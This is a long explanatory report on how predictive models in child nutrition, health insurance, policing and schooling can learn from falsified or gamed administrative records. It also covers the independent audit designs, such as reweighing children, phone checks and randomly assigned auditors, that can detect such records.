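Dimagi, which makes CommCare, a phone app for frontline workers, trained its model on data from 22,767 children in Madhya Pradesh and Odisha. The children were in a programme that the American India Foundation, a charity, runs alongside Anganwadi centres. The other model, from Kenya, is described in *Forecasting acute childhood malnutrition in Kenya using machine learning* (Tadesse, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025) and uses monthly reports from health facilities to forecast malnutrition in each sub-county. Checchi, AbuKoura and colleagues (2026) attempted something similar in *Predicting the burden of acute malnutrition in drought-prone regions of Kenya*, but took their labels from household surveys, which makes their study a useful comparison.

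| | Dimagi | Tadesse and colleagues | Checchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A child's recorded status worsens within 60 days | Share of young clinic visitors with acute malnutrition | Acute malnutrition among children in surveyed households |
| Who recorded it | The programme's own field workers | Staff at 17,324 health facilities | Survey teams |
| Did they face targets? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but they worked outside the clinics' reporting |
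| Test data | Other records from the same programme | Later months of the same clinic records | Surveys left out of training |

### What Dimagi's model learned to predict

The model uses 120 days of a child's history to predict whether, in the next 60 days, the child will become stunted, wasted or underweight, or become more underweight. In the test data, about 16% of cases got worse. When the model flagged enough children to find half of those cases, 55% of its flags were correct. In the field, each village received a list of the four children most at risk. In the test data, 32% of the children on such lists got worse, and the lists included 48% of all those who did.

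"Got worse" here means that the recorded z-score fell, which can happen without any change in the child. Suppose a girl's true height-for-age z-score stays at −1.8, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Whenever a worker has recorded her as normal, the next measurement has about a one in three chance of falling below −2 and labelling her as newly stunted. Copying an old weight has a similar effect, because the underweight cut-off rises with age. A model can predict both kinds of false decline, because they happen to children already near the cut-off, and the test would count those predictions as correct.

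One of the model's inputs, the average time taken to complete the visit form, may reflect the worker more than the child. It ranked slightly above the child's birth weight in importance. Sick children may take longer to examine, but a short time could also mean that the worker hurried or guessed. Dimagi warns that these rankings show correlations, not causes, and that data quality varied between sites. If the model's false alarms clustered around particular workers, that would suggest it had partly learned how they keep records.

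None of this shows that anyone falsified the data. The charity's staff are not government workers, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether their pay or standing depended on the children's results.

#### A trial without independent weighing

A randomised trial of the model came close to a proper test. *Targeting nutrition intervention using machine learning prediction of future malnutrition in India* (von Grafenstein, 2024), the trial's registration, describes a plan covering 300 villages. In half of them, workers would see the risk scores and the charity's facilitators would counsel the families of high-risk children, while workers in the other half would not see the scores. An experiment like this could show whether workers copy predictions, but only if outsiders weigh the children.

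In this trial, the charity supplied the children's measurements from before and after the programme. IDinsight, the research organisation evaluating the programme, separately surveyed caregivers about diet, illness and childcare. According to Sivaramakrishnan's Dimagi presentation *Revolutionizing Child Nutrition* (2025), the facilitators who make the visits also record the measurements. A facilitator who had counselled a family 14 times in four months might therefore also have measured the child at the end.

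The registry lists no results, although the trial was due to finish in April 2025. Dimagi says the short intervention limited its ability to measure a change in growth. If facilitators had been exaggerating the progress of the children they counselled, the records should have shown some improvement. The lack of a measurable change is therefore weak evidence that they were honest, partly because a trial of 1,200 children could miss a modest exaggeration. According to the registration, the trial could detect a difference of 0.003 standard deviations, but a figure nearer 0.1 would be realistic. Sivaramakrishnan lists independent measurement before and after among the project's lessons.

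### Kenya's clinic records and household surveys

Tadesse and colleagues sorted each sub-county's monthly malnutrition rate into five bands, from under 3% to 30% or more, and trained models to forecast the band. They scored the models on how well their forecasts separated each band from the others, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For forecasts six months ahead, the best model scored 0.86, while averaging recent months, which is close to what the health ministry does now, scored 0.73.

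The most useful inputs were the same clinics' earlier malnutrition rates, so a persistent error in the records, such as leaving out malnourished children every month, would do little harm to the score and might even raise it.

Missing reports could have the same effect without dishonesty. Averaged across counties, facilities had malnutrition data for only 44% of months, and Tadesse and colleagues could not tell whether a zero meant that there were no malnourished children or that the facility had not reported. They also tried a model whose only inputs were satellite estimates of plant growth, which clinic staff cannot alter. It scored 0.77 at six months, but its labels still came from the clinics.

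Checchi and colleagues used surveys of 44,218 children in northern Kenya from 2015 to 2019. They trained their models on all the surveyed areas except one, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each area. Their best model of acute malnutrition was off by 3.6 percentage points on average and identified 17 of the 23 cases in which at least 20% of children were malnourished. They called the performance "largely disappointing".

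An easier test is not the only possible reason the clinic-based model scored better. The two studies cover different regions and years and use different measures of success, and the survey-based models did not have the area's previous malnutrition rate as an input. Children seen at clinics are also more likely to be sick than children in a household survey. The clinic records average 8% acute malnutrition across counties, while Kenya's 2022 household survey found 5% nationally.

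In northern Kenya, recent admissions to malnutrition treatment were among the inputs most closely associated with the survey results, so these routine records did reflect real malnutrition, whatever their faults. Comparing the clinic-based forecasts with a survey of the same sub-county in the same month would show how much of the 0.86 reflects children's health and how much reflects reporting habits.

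### When good care changes the data

A model can spoil its own training data even if every record is accurate. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes a simulation of what would happen if doctors acted on a model's predictions of death and the hospital then retrained the model on the resulting records. The simulation was based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two American institutions.

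ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. Specificity here is the share of surviving patients whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. In another scenario, the hospital built a model to predict death after it had started using one that predicted kidney injury, and the new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When two models were in use at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

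Suppose 100 patients arrive with the same warning signs, and 40 of them would die without extra care. Doctors respond to the model's warnings and save 20. The records correctly show 20 deaths, so a model retrained on them puts the risk at 20% instead of 40%. That is right for patients who get the extra care, but if doctors see the lower figure and give less of that care, more patients will die.

A nutrition model could go wrong in the same way if early visits prevented thin children from becoming underweight. Mount Sinai recommends tracking which patients a prediction affected. In a nutrition programme, this would help developers account for the effect of real visits, but it would not reveal invented weights. The exact losses in accuracy may not hold for nutrition, because they depend on how the researchers assumed doctors would respond.

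### When diagnoses raise an insurer's payment

American health insurance provides data on what happens when payments depend on what people record. Medicare is the public insurance for older Americans, and 55% of those eligible now get it through private insurers, under Medicare Advantage. The government pays each insurer a fixed sum per member, adjusted by a risk score. Recording more diagnoses raises the score and therefore the payment.

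MedPAC is the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. Its report *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) estimates that Medicare Advantage members' risk scores were about 14% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare in 2024, and will be about 10% higher in 2026. By law, the government cuts the scores by at least 5.9%. The remaining excess of about 4% costs $22 billion a year.

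MedPAC calls the difference "coding intensity", a term that covers both fraud and more complete recording of real illnesses. It says the available data often cannot separate the two. People arguing about money often ignore the distinction. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which defends hospitals against similar accusations from insurers, cites MedPAC for $40 billion in overpayments due to "upcoding", which usually means exaggerating diagnoses. Buck (2026) takes the insurers' side in *MedPAC*, a memo for the advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance, and cites a government analysis that puts coding intensity at only 1.5% to 2%.

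The estimated gap has narrowed mainly because the government phased in a new risk model between 2024 and 2026. Officials could reduce the overpayment this way without determining which diagnoses were false. But the standard 5.9% cut applies to every insurer, and their scores differ widely. Eight insurers had scores more than 20% above traditional Medicare in 2024, while 16% of members were in plans whose excess was smaller than the cut. The cut penalises those plans, just as a health ministry would penalise honest districts if it lowered every district's reported results by the same percentage.

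The loop is also incomplete because the government does not retrain the payment model on insurers' diagnoses. The 2027 model still uses 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending from traditional Medicare, according to ASHE, an association of hospital engineers. CMS (2026), the agency that runs Medicare, had proposed moving to 2023 and 2024 data from the same source. It also proposed no longer counting diagnoses that insurers add from old charts without linking them to a visit, and ASHE reports that this change will go ahead. Doctors in traditional Medicare have reasons to add diagnoses too, so the source is not neutral, but an insurer cannot change the next model by padding its own records. A model trained on Poshan Tracker data would lack this protection if its labels came from the workers whose performance officials judge.

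### Ranking those most likely to exaggerate

Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, propose a way to decide whom to audit when nobody knows the true diagnosis rate. They assume that an insurer weighs the extra payment from a higher rate against the difficulty and risk of exaggerating, and that insurers differ in how much that risk deters them. In their simplest example, the best choice for the insurer is

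reported rate = true rate + 1/(2λ)

where λ measures how strongly the insurer is deterred. Suppose insurer A has λ = 10 and healthy members, 5% of whom have the disease. It reports 10%. Insurer B has λ = 30 and sicker members, 12% of whom have the disease. It reports about 13.7%. An auditor who went by the reported rates would investigate B, although A exaggerates three times as much. If A had B's members, it would report 17%.

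The method estimates what would happen in such a swap. The researchers train a model to predict diagnoses from people's characteristics and their insurer. They then change the insurer while keeping the people the same, and rank insurers by how much the predicted rate changes. The ranking indicates which insurers are likely to exaggerate more, but it can't establish how much any of them exaggerates.

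Chang and colleagues tested this on 20 invented insurers. When the insurers' members differed greatly, seven audits chosen by the method found an average of 86% of the five worst offenders, compared with 52% for software that looks for unusual records. The method had no advantage when the members were alike.

The researchers could not get the private insurers' claims, so their real-world test ranked US states by how often traditional Medicare recorded diabetes. States that ranked as more prone to exaggerate tended to have more for-profit providers, but the links were weak, with the strongest correlation at 0.29. That correlation was statistically significant on its own, but the researchers compared the ranking with 104 state statistics, and about five of those would pass the same test by chance.

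The method would compare Anganwadi centres' recorded underweight rates among similar children, but it assumes that every remaining difference comes from gaming. A worker who fed and advised families unusually well would look the same as one who invented healthy weights. The ranking could therefore help decide where to weigh children again, but it couldn't establish who had falsified records. Chang and colleagues recommend running the method alongside existing audits at first, without acting on the results.

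### AI that helps write the record

Since 2023, "ambient scribes", software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes, have also begun to change how doctors record diagnoses. GAO, the US government's audit office, cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

The best measurement is in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), which compared 698 doctors who used an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, with 867 who did not, before and after adoption. Users billed 1.81 more units of work a week, worth about $3,000 a year. They also saw 0.8 more patients a week, so part of the increase was real work. The rest could be more care per visit, more accurate coding or exaggeration, and the study can't distinguish these. Insurers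 did not reject more of the claims, but an accepted claim doesn't prove that a diagnosis was right. Doctors also chose whether to use the tool, so users may have differed in ways that affected their billing.

Other figures come from organisations with a stake in the answer. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) cites a scribe vendor's finding that diagnoses counting towards risk scores rose by 14% per visit at a health system using its scribe. *Payer study* (HFMA, 2026) reports that a data firm working with insurers estimated that hospitals' AI coding had added $2.3 billion to spending over three years. An expert on the hospitals' side replied that documentation had become more accurate. Axios reported that insurers and providers in one working group did agree that coding intensity had risen as scribes spread.

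Dai and colleagues point out that busy doctors often leave out long-standing conditions, so a longer list of diagnoses may be a better record. They suggest comparing the audio of randomly chosen visits with the signed notes, which would expose diagnoses that nobody had discussed. Weights in a village register usually can't be checked this way because there is no recording to compare them with.

They also report that the insurer Cigna responded by automatically paying many high-level claims at one level lower from October 2025, unless the notes clearly justified the higher level. If insurers reduce payments to all clinics because records have become fuller, a clinic that never adopted a scribe will be paid less for the same work. Honest districts would face the same problem if a model set their targets from neighbours' inflated reports.

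### Police records as a comparison

Predictive policing shows that an agency can use a model built on records with documented faults. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), Richardson, Schultz and Crawford examined 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing systems while under investigation or court-supervised reform for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In Chicago, they found that data from such policing had gone directly into the city's predictive system. In Maricopa County, Arizona, too little information was public for them to judge whether this had happened.

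Their term "dirty data" includes both figures that officers deliberately manipulated and records of biased or unlawful policing. A record of an unlawful arrest can accurately show what the police did, but it is a poor label for where crime occurs. When officers hold back complaints to improve their figures, as in Campbell's example, the record itself is false. Sending more patrols to an area can then increase recorded crime there even if every later report is honest.

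Nutrition records have a similar weakness if workers find malnutrition mainly where they look for it. But while police may gain from making more arrests, a nutrition worker may gain from recording fewer malnourished children. A model trained on those records would send help away from the places that undercount most, whereas a policing model sends more officers to places already heavily policed. The American cases make it plausible that a health ministry would train a model on records it had reason to doubt. They don't measure how much a model's predictions made later records worse, and they are not evidence that any nutrition programme has trained a model on such records.

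## Which independent measurements catch false records

To find out whether a model has learned from false records, someone has to reweigh the children or recheck the visits. That person should have no stake in the result and should not work for anyone who does. Researchers and governments use five main designs for these checks, and each catches different false entries.

| Design | Who checks, and whom | What the worker knows beforehand | Catches | Misses | Cost |
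|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household revisits | Outsiders go to homes drawn at random from her records | That someone may check, but not where | Invented visits and rations | False weights, and families not on the list | Moderate, with one trip per home |
| Remeasurement | Outsiders weigh random children again within days | That someone may check, but not whom | False weights and heights, faulty scales | Absent and unregistered children | High, with trained staff, good scales and fast travel |
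| Phone calls | A call centre rings random beneficiaries | That calls will come, but not to whom | Visits and payments that never happened | False weights, and people without phones | Low |
| Outside auditors | Specialists inspect sites, stock and paperwork | Often the date | Missing services, equipment and food | False entries that appear in every document | High per site |
| National surveys | Survey teams measure children in random homes | Little, since she plays no part | A biased rate for a state or district | Which record is false | Very high, so years apart |

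### Revisiting homes

In Pakistan, auditors could not confirm about 36% of the visits that Lady Health Workers had reported. If 36% of one worker's reported visits were false and an auditor checked five at random, the chance that all five were genuine would be 0.64⁵, or about 11%. The auditor would therefore have about an 89% chance of finding at least one false visit.

It is much harder to catch a worker who invents only a few.

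| Share of visits that are false | 5 checks | 10 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 36% | 89% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The table assumes that auditors classify every visit correctly, but in practice they can fail to confirm genuine visits. If that happens for 5% of genuine visits, a government that checked five visits per worker and punished a single failure would punish about 23% of its completely honest workers in every round. Waiting for two failures out of five would reduce that to about 2%, but would also miss about four in ten of the workers with 36% false visits. It would therefore be better to respond to a single failure by checking more of the worker's visits than by cutting their pay.

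Checks can prevent false entries as well as find them. In the earlier example of a worker who could gain 500 rupees by lying, the lie stopped being worthwhile once she had a one in 20 chance of being caught. Auditors could create that chance by checking 5% of her entries, provided that she was penalized when caught.

An auditor who samples addresses from the worker's own list of visits will catch invented visits but miss families she left off the list. To find those families, the auditor has to sample homes from the whole village. In Madhya Pradesh, volunteers weighed the children they found, instead of those in the register, and discovered malnourished children whom the centres had not listed.

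### Weighing a child again within days

A delayed audit is less likely to catch a false weight than a visit that never happened, because the child keeps growing. If a worker records 9.8 kg for a boy who weighs 9.6 kg, an auditor who weighs him six weeks later could find the entry correct, since a boy of his age on the underweight cut-off gains about 150 g a month. For a newborn, who gains roughly 200 g a week, a similar error would disappear in seven days.

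Two honest weighings of the same child can differ, even on the same afternoon. A child who drinks a cup of milk between them gains about 200 g, the same as the difference between the boy's true weight and the false one. Auditors therefore can't conclude much from one child, but they can from a centre's average. If honest repeat weighings differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 300 g, the average difference for 25 children has a standard error of only 60 g. An average discrepancy of half a kilogram, roughly what India's September 2023 figures implied, would be unmistakable, and even 200 g would be unlikely to be due to chance.

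That would prove a bias but not that anyone lied, because a faulty scale could cause the same difference. The auditor could check for this by weighing each child on the centre's scale as well as her own. If both show 9.6 kg and the register has 9.8 kg, the scale did not cause the difference. She should also read the scale before she sees the register, because the recorded weight may influence her reading.

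Workers should know that someone may reweigh the children, but not which children or when. The volunteers in North Toraja knew about the study, so the comparison showed how well they could measure, not what they wrote down on an ordinary day.

### Phoning the people who should have received something

Checking a record by phone costs much less than travelling to check it in person. A mother can say whether a worker came last week, put the child on a scale or handed over a ration. She usually can't confirm the child's weight, because she has no scale and can only repeat the number that the worker told her or wrote on the child's card. If that number is false, her answer will appear to confirm it independently.

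The best test of phone checks comes from a farm payment scheme. In May 2018, the Indian state of Telangana began giving 5.7 million farmers cheques worth about $900 million in total, which they needed to buy seed and fertiliser before the monsoon. An agricultural officer managed the distribution in each mandal, the same unit of villages used in the later scorecard experiment. In *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery using Phone-Based Monitoring*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2020) randomly selected about a quarter of the state's 498 mandal officers for monitoring.

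The state's commissioner of agriculture told these officers by video conference, and again by letter, that a call centre would phone at least 100 farmers in each officer's area. The callers would ask whether and when the cheque had arrived and whether there had been any corruption. The officers and their supervisors would see the results. The call centre interviewed 22,127 farmers within two weeks. The researchers used bank records of cashed cheques to judge whether the monitoring had worked.

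In the unmonitored mandals, 83% of farmers eventually cashed a cheque, and 69% did so before the monsoon. Monitoring raised these shares by 1.3 and 2.4 percentage points. The number of farmers left unpaid fell by 7.8%, so nearly 18,000 more people received their money. Only about 60% of farmers had a listed mobile number, but the researchers found no sign that officers had favoured them over farmers who could not be called.

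The calls cost 3.6 cents for each extra dollar that reached a farmer. The extra payments came to about $1 million, so the calls cost roughly $36,000 in total, or about $1.60 per interview.

Officers seem to have worked harder because they expected the calls, not because they learned anything from them. Farmers had already received nearly 95% of the cheques they would ever get by the time the reports came out, and the gap between monitored and unmonitored mandals did not change afterwards.

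#### How reliable the answers were

The farmers' answers matched the bank records in 88.6% of cases, but random answers with the same share of positives would have matched in about 72%, because most farmers were paid. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that the calls were good enough to show which officers needed prompting, but probably not for serious personnel decisions unless the results covered several rounds.

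The state's scorecards for village secretaries, like the scheme for agricultural officers, attached no money to the results. The secretaries' scores came from their own reports, which became slightly more inflated without any visible improvement in the villages. The agricultural officers' results came from farmers, whose answers the officers could not edit, and more farmers were paid. The jobs were very different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it supports asking the people who receive a service instead of those who provide it.

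The trial measured cashed cheques rather than anything the officers wrote, so it does not show that phone calls reduce false records. In a nutrition programme, calls would be most useful for checking visits and rations. The programme would also have to verify the phone numbers, since a worker who registers families could invent a family and enter a friend's number for it.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

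An outside inspector isn't independent if the people being inspected can hire someone else instead. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to cause heavy pollution must hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state's pollution board. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly chose about half of 473 plants and changed this arrangement for them (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

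The other plants kept hiring their own auditors, paying about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements they reported.

The experiment made four changes for the selected plants:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to pay for real measurements.
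- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, typically 10 days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how close an auditor's readings were to these backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The comparison showed that 29% of the auditors' readings at these plants falsely put the plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were bunched just below the limit, like the German birth weights.

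Under the new system, false reports of compliance were 80% less common. Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants and reported more honestly under the new system, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

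The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without backchecks, auditors could take the higher pay and report no more accurately, and backchecks would do less if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor. Even under the reform, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly just for that day.

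More inspections alone had much less effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives preliminary results for a second treatment in the same project, which overlapped with the first. In a larger sample that included the plants subject to audits, government teams inspected a randomly chosen half about four times a year instead of twice. The regulator cited the plants with extra inspections for more violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers think penalties were still too many steps away from an inspection to deter pollution.

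#### Applying the Gujarat rules to health records

Health programmes have similar conflicts of interest. In Burkina Faso, managers' pay depended partly on the scores of the clinics they audited. An Anganwadi worker's supervisor may sign the list that releases the worker's bonus while also answering to the district for the same figures. A state could instead bring in supervisors from elsewhere, assign them at random, pay them from a central budget and have someone else reweigh a fifth of the children they checked.

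The most useful idea to borrow is the accuracy bonus, which would tie part of a worker's pay to how closely her recorded weights matched a surprise reweighing. India's coverage bonus pays as much for an invented weight as for a real one. Under an accuracy bonus, a worker would gain nothing by making a child look healthier or thinner. The bonus would have to depend on her average over many children, because one child's weight can change between weighings after just a drink of milk. The programme would also have to replace broken scales first, or the bonus would be unfair to the workers using them.

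### Testing the same pupils again

The largest direct remeasurement of an official Indian dataset was in schools. Every year, Madhya Pradesh tested about seven million pupils in its government schools, and their own teachers supervised and marked most of the tests. *Myths of Official Measurement* (Abhijeet Singh, 2020) compared the official results from January 2017 with the results of a second test a month later in 283 schools. Outsiders supervised and marked the second test, which repeated some of the multiple-choice questions from the official one.

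| Subject | Correct answers, official test | Correct answers, independent retest |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 64.0% | 25.1% |
| Hindi | 71.7% | 37.9% |

The results affected neither the pupils' promotion to the next class nor the teachers' pay, yet the official scores were about twice as high. One teacher said that if he reported Cs instead of As, someone would come "from the administration with a stick asking why". Health workers in Ethiopia and India described the same fear.

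Pupils might have scored lower on the second test because they had forgotten things within a month or tried less hard. Singh tested this in Grade 8, where the state used several versions of the paper and outsiders marked the answers. The gap between the two scores was about half the Grade 7 gap at the same schools in maths, and about a quarter of it in Hindi. Forgetting would not explain that difference, because it does not depend on who marks the paper. Researchers also sat in on 52 classrooms and saw pupils copying in nearly all of them. They also saw teachers giving hints or helping to correct wrong answers.

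*Myths of Official Measurement* (Singh and Berg, 2024), a later version of the study, reports that only about 53% of pupils were present for the unannounced retest, compared with nearly all for the official test. Those who came had slightly better official results than average, so the official scores may have been exaggerated a little more than the retest showed. Anyone who reweighs children at an Anganwadi centre will face the same problem and should also weigh the absent children at home.

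Although the official scores were far too high, schools that ranked high in the official test also tended to rank high in the retest, so a model could have used the data to rank schools. But the exaggeration was greatest for the weakest pupils, whom the test was supposed to identify for extra help. Singh warns that the rankings may have stayed informative because officials acted on the scores and not on the ranks. In the Indian state that ranked its districts on health indicators, staff had a direct reason to distort the rankings.

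#### Paper and tablets in Andhra Pradesh

Singh then ran an experiment in more than 2,400 schools in one district of Andhra Pradesh (Singh 2024, *Improving Administrative Data at Scale*). A lottery assigned clusters of schools to one of two versions of a Grade 4 test. At 768 schools, staff gave the test on paper and officials marked it elsewhere. At the other 1,694, a visiting government official brought tablets that showed each pupil one question at a time.

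Within two weeks, outsiders retested pupils on paper at 117 of the schools. The original paper tests had overstated pupils' results by 16 to 20 percentage points. Tablet scores were 2 to 4 points below the retest, a difference that could be due to chance or to pupils' unfamiliarity with tablets. Tablets made it harder to copy and to correct answers afterwards, but tablet testing also put an outsider in the room, which may explain part of the improvement.

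The retest also provided an independent measurement for checking fraud-detection software, which most such software lacks. Singh used a method from Italy that flags classrooms with high scores, little variation and unusually similar answers. It flagged 38–43% of classrooms that took the paper test and 2–5% of those that used tablets. In the flagged schools, official scores were 17 to 21 points above the retest, while in the others there was little difference on average. This is much stronger support than the Rajasthan diligence score has, which rests on 36 observations. A health ministry could run the same check by reweighing children at flagged and unflagged centres, as long as it chose both at random.

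A school retest is easier to interpret than a second weighing, because a pupil who can't divide in January is unlikely to learn how by February without help. But Singh found signs that some teachers had used spare papers for revision before the retest. An auditor who announces a reweighing date gives a worker similar time to prepare, for instance by making sure the thinnest children stay at home.

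### National surveys make mistakes too

India's National Family Health Survey has been the main survey used to check Poshan Tracker, but its surveyors have a reason to finish quickly. They often weigh and measure children at the end of a long interview, when everyone is tired, and many parents aren't sure of their child's birth date.

Dwivedi and colleagues assessed the survey's 2015–16 and 2019–21 rounds. Three of the four researchers work at the institute that runs the survey, so the assessment is not fully independent, though its findings are unflattering. For comparison, *Anthropometric data quality assessment in multisurvey studies of child growth* (Perumal, Namaste and colleagues, 2020) reports the same measures for 145 national surveys.

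| Measure | India, 2015–16 | India, 2019–21 | Median of 145 surveys | Middle half of those surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children measured | 98.5% | 96.6% | 96% | 93–98% |
| Digit preference in heights | 15.2% | 14.4% | 15% | 10–24% |
| Implausible height-for-age | 3.4% | 2.3% | 1.6% | 0.7–2.9% |
| Standard deviation, height-for-age | 1.77 | 1.85 | 1.59 | 1.41–1.78 |
| Standard deviation, weight-for-height | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.30 | 1.18–1.43 |

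Surveyors in India in 2019–21 rounded heights about as often as surveyors elsewhere, and far less often than the staff who keep Brazil's routine records. The spread of the scores is more worrying, because it grew between the two rounds and was wider than in at least three-quarters of the other surveys. Guidelines suggest a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.2. Part of the excess may be real, since children differ so much across India, but random measurement error probably contributes. Data quality also varied greatly between states.

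Random error makes malnutrition look more common than it is, so the survey may exaggerate it. As a rough estimate, if weight-for-height scores follow a bell curve with a true spread of 1.2, and random error accounts for the rest of the measured spread, the wasting rate in 2019–21 would have been about 14% instead of 19.3%. If the true spread was 1.0, as in the healthy reference population, the rate would have been about 10%.

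Both figures are well above the 6% that Poshan Tracker showed in September 2023 and the 3% it showed in August 2026. The survey's random errors could explain part of the gap in wasting, but not all. The assessment does not cover the 2023–24 round, and researchers will need that round's child-level data to repeat the calculation. These measures would not detect a bias that moved every weight in the same direction. To find one, the institute would need to have a second team reweigh some of the same children.

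### What India's auditors found in Anganwadi records

The Comptroller and Auditor General of India audits the state governments that run Anganwadi centres. Its staff compare sets of records and visit centres with local officials. In several states, they found contradictions between records about basic facts.

West Bengal reported that all of its 119,481 Anganwadi centres were operating, but the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Performance Audit of Anganwadi Services under Integrated Child Development Services* found in a district's own files that 26 of the 232 centres under one project office were not, because they lacked staff and adequate premises. In Madhya Pradesh, the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Establishment and Functioning of Anganwadi and Adequacy of Working Women Hostels* (2026) found that the online portal differed from the centres' paper records, and that reported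 coverage differed significantly from what auditors verified on their visits. The auditors recommended regularly checking the portal against actual conditions at the centres.

A Tamil Nadu audit found different numbers of beneficiaries in the state's own system, in Poshan Tracker and in the monthly reports, as The New Indian Express reported in *Beneficiary data, monitoring inadequate in ICDS*. At least two of the three totals must be wrong. Matching totals would have proved little, since the same worker may supply all three.

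#### Odisha: comparing people with money and rice with its label

Auditors can also compare a record with something another office controls, such as spending. Odisha reported that it had reached all of the nearly 22 million people it planned to feed between 2018 and 2023, a total that adds up the counts for each year. Feeding them all would have cost 54.3 billion rupees at the approved rates, but the state spent only 47.8 billion. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Performance Audit of Implementation of POSHAN including Integrated Child Development Services* (2025) concluded that either some people had gone without food or the state had given the central government false information. In the six districts auditors examined, 198,103 people had received no food.

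At 60 centres, the auditors and local officials weighed 115 bags of rice and compared the results with the labels. The bags were short by 673 kg in total, or almost 6 kg each on average. A register of children's weights needs the same kind of check, with a sample of the children weighed again and the results compared with the register.

The auditors relied on the records for information about the children themselves. Workers had not measured 177,133 of the about 3.8 million children due for weighing in the six districts, and the auditors warned that some of these might be malnourished. The records showed only 4.4% of the measured children as moderately or severely malnourished, while in the national survey of 2023–24, 19% of young children were wasted and 32% were underweight. Malnutrition rates vary by district, but reweighing a few hundred of the measured children would probably have revealed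 more than counting the unmeasured ones.

#### Gujarat: an improvement that came from a lower target

The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Implementation of Integrated Child Development Services Scheme* (2024) covered 99 centres in eight randomly chosen districts of Gujarat. It shows how figures from the people under audit can mislead an independent auditor. The shortfall in home visits fell from 49% to 5% in two years, and the auditors wrote that the department "picked it up well". Dividing the same figures by the number of centres gives a different impression.

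| Year | Visits required per centre | Visits reported per centre | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 1,500 | 1,006 | 33% |
| 2020–21 | 1,500 | 769 | 49% |
| 2021–22 | 607 | 517 | 15% |
| 2022–23 | 530 | 502 | 5% |

Visits per centre fell by about a third between 2020–21 and 2022–23, to 502, but the shortfall shrank because the requirement fell much faster. Against the old requirement of 1,500, workers would have missed two-thirds of their visits in 2022–23. The figures came from the project offices, so even the 502 visits are only what workers reported.

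#### Checking the scale first

The simplest way to check a recorded weight is to see whether the centre had a scale to weigh the child. An auditor can do this in a few minutes without weighing anyone. In an earlier national audit, which according to Down To Earth covered 2,730 centres in 13 states, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India found no working baby scale at 26% of them. The Gujarat auditors also found centres without equipment for measuring growth. If such a centre records new weights every month, the worker is either borrowing a scale or inventing the numbers.

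These audits usually come too late to correct a child's record. The Odisha audit covered the years up to March 2023 but carries a 2025 report number, and by 2025 many of the children had outgrown the programme. Auditors could still ask states to arrange random reweighing every month, and then check whether the states did it properly.

### New Zealand's plan for regular reviews

New Zealand planned to look for gaming of its national health targets from early on. *Draft process for monitoring for gaming of health targets* (Hamblin and Williams, 2024), an email exchange between officials, describes a review every six months by the Ministry of Health and the Health Quality & Safety Commission, with the first due in January or February 2025. Health New Zealand, which runs the public hospitals, would also monitor for gaming and deal with any cases it found.

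Reviewers would start from a fixed set of questions and measures for each target but could also look at other evidence, which makes it harder for hospitals to prepare. They would also look for unintended consequences, such as care that suffers because no target covers it. The ministry probably has an interest in the targets' success, so the reviews' independence would depend largely on the commission. Richard Hamblin, a director at the commission, thought the plan was "on the right lines" and asked whether the Treasury and the prime minister's department had discussed it.

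The exchange took place before the first review and contains no results. It is evidence that a government took gaming seriously enough to plan for it, but it can't show whether six-monthly reviews find or discourage false records.

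## How a small audited sample corrects statistics and tests a model

Reweighing every child in a country would be far too expensive, but a ministry can use an audited sample, which is a random set of records for which someone independent has repeated the measurement. The ministry can compare the new weights with the recorded ones to estimate the average error across all the records, then correct the official rate.

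In an invented example, workers in a district keep records for 100,000 children and have recorded 14% of them as underweight. Auditors choose 1,000 of the children at random and weigh them again within days.

| | Underweight when reweighed | Not underweight when reweighed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as underweight | 130 | 10 | 140 |
| Recorded as not underweight | 110 | 750 | 860 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

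The example treats the auditors' weights as the truth, although even careful weighings differ slightly.

### The difference estimator

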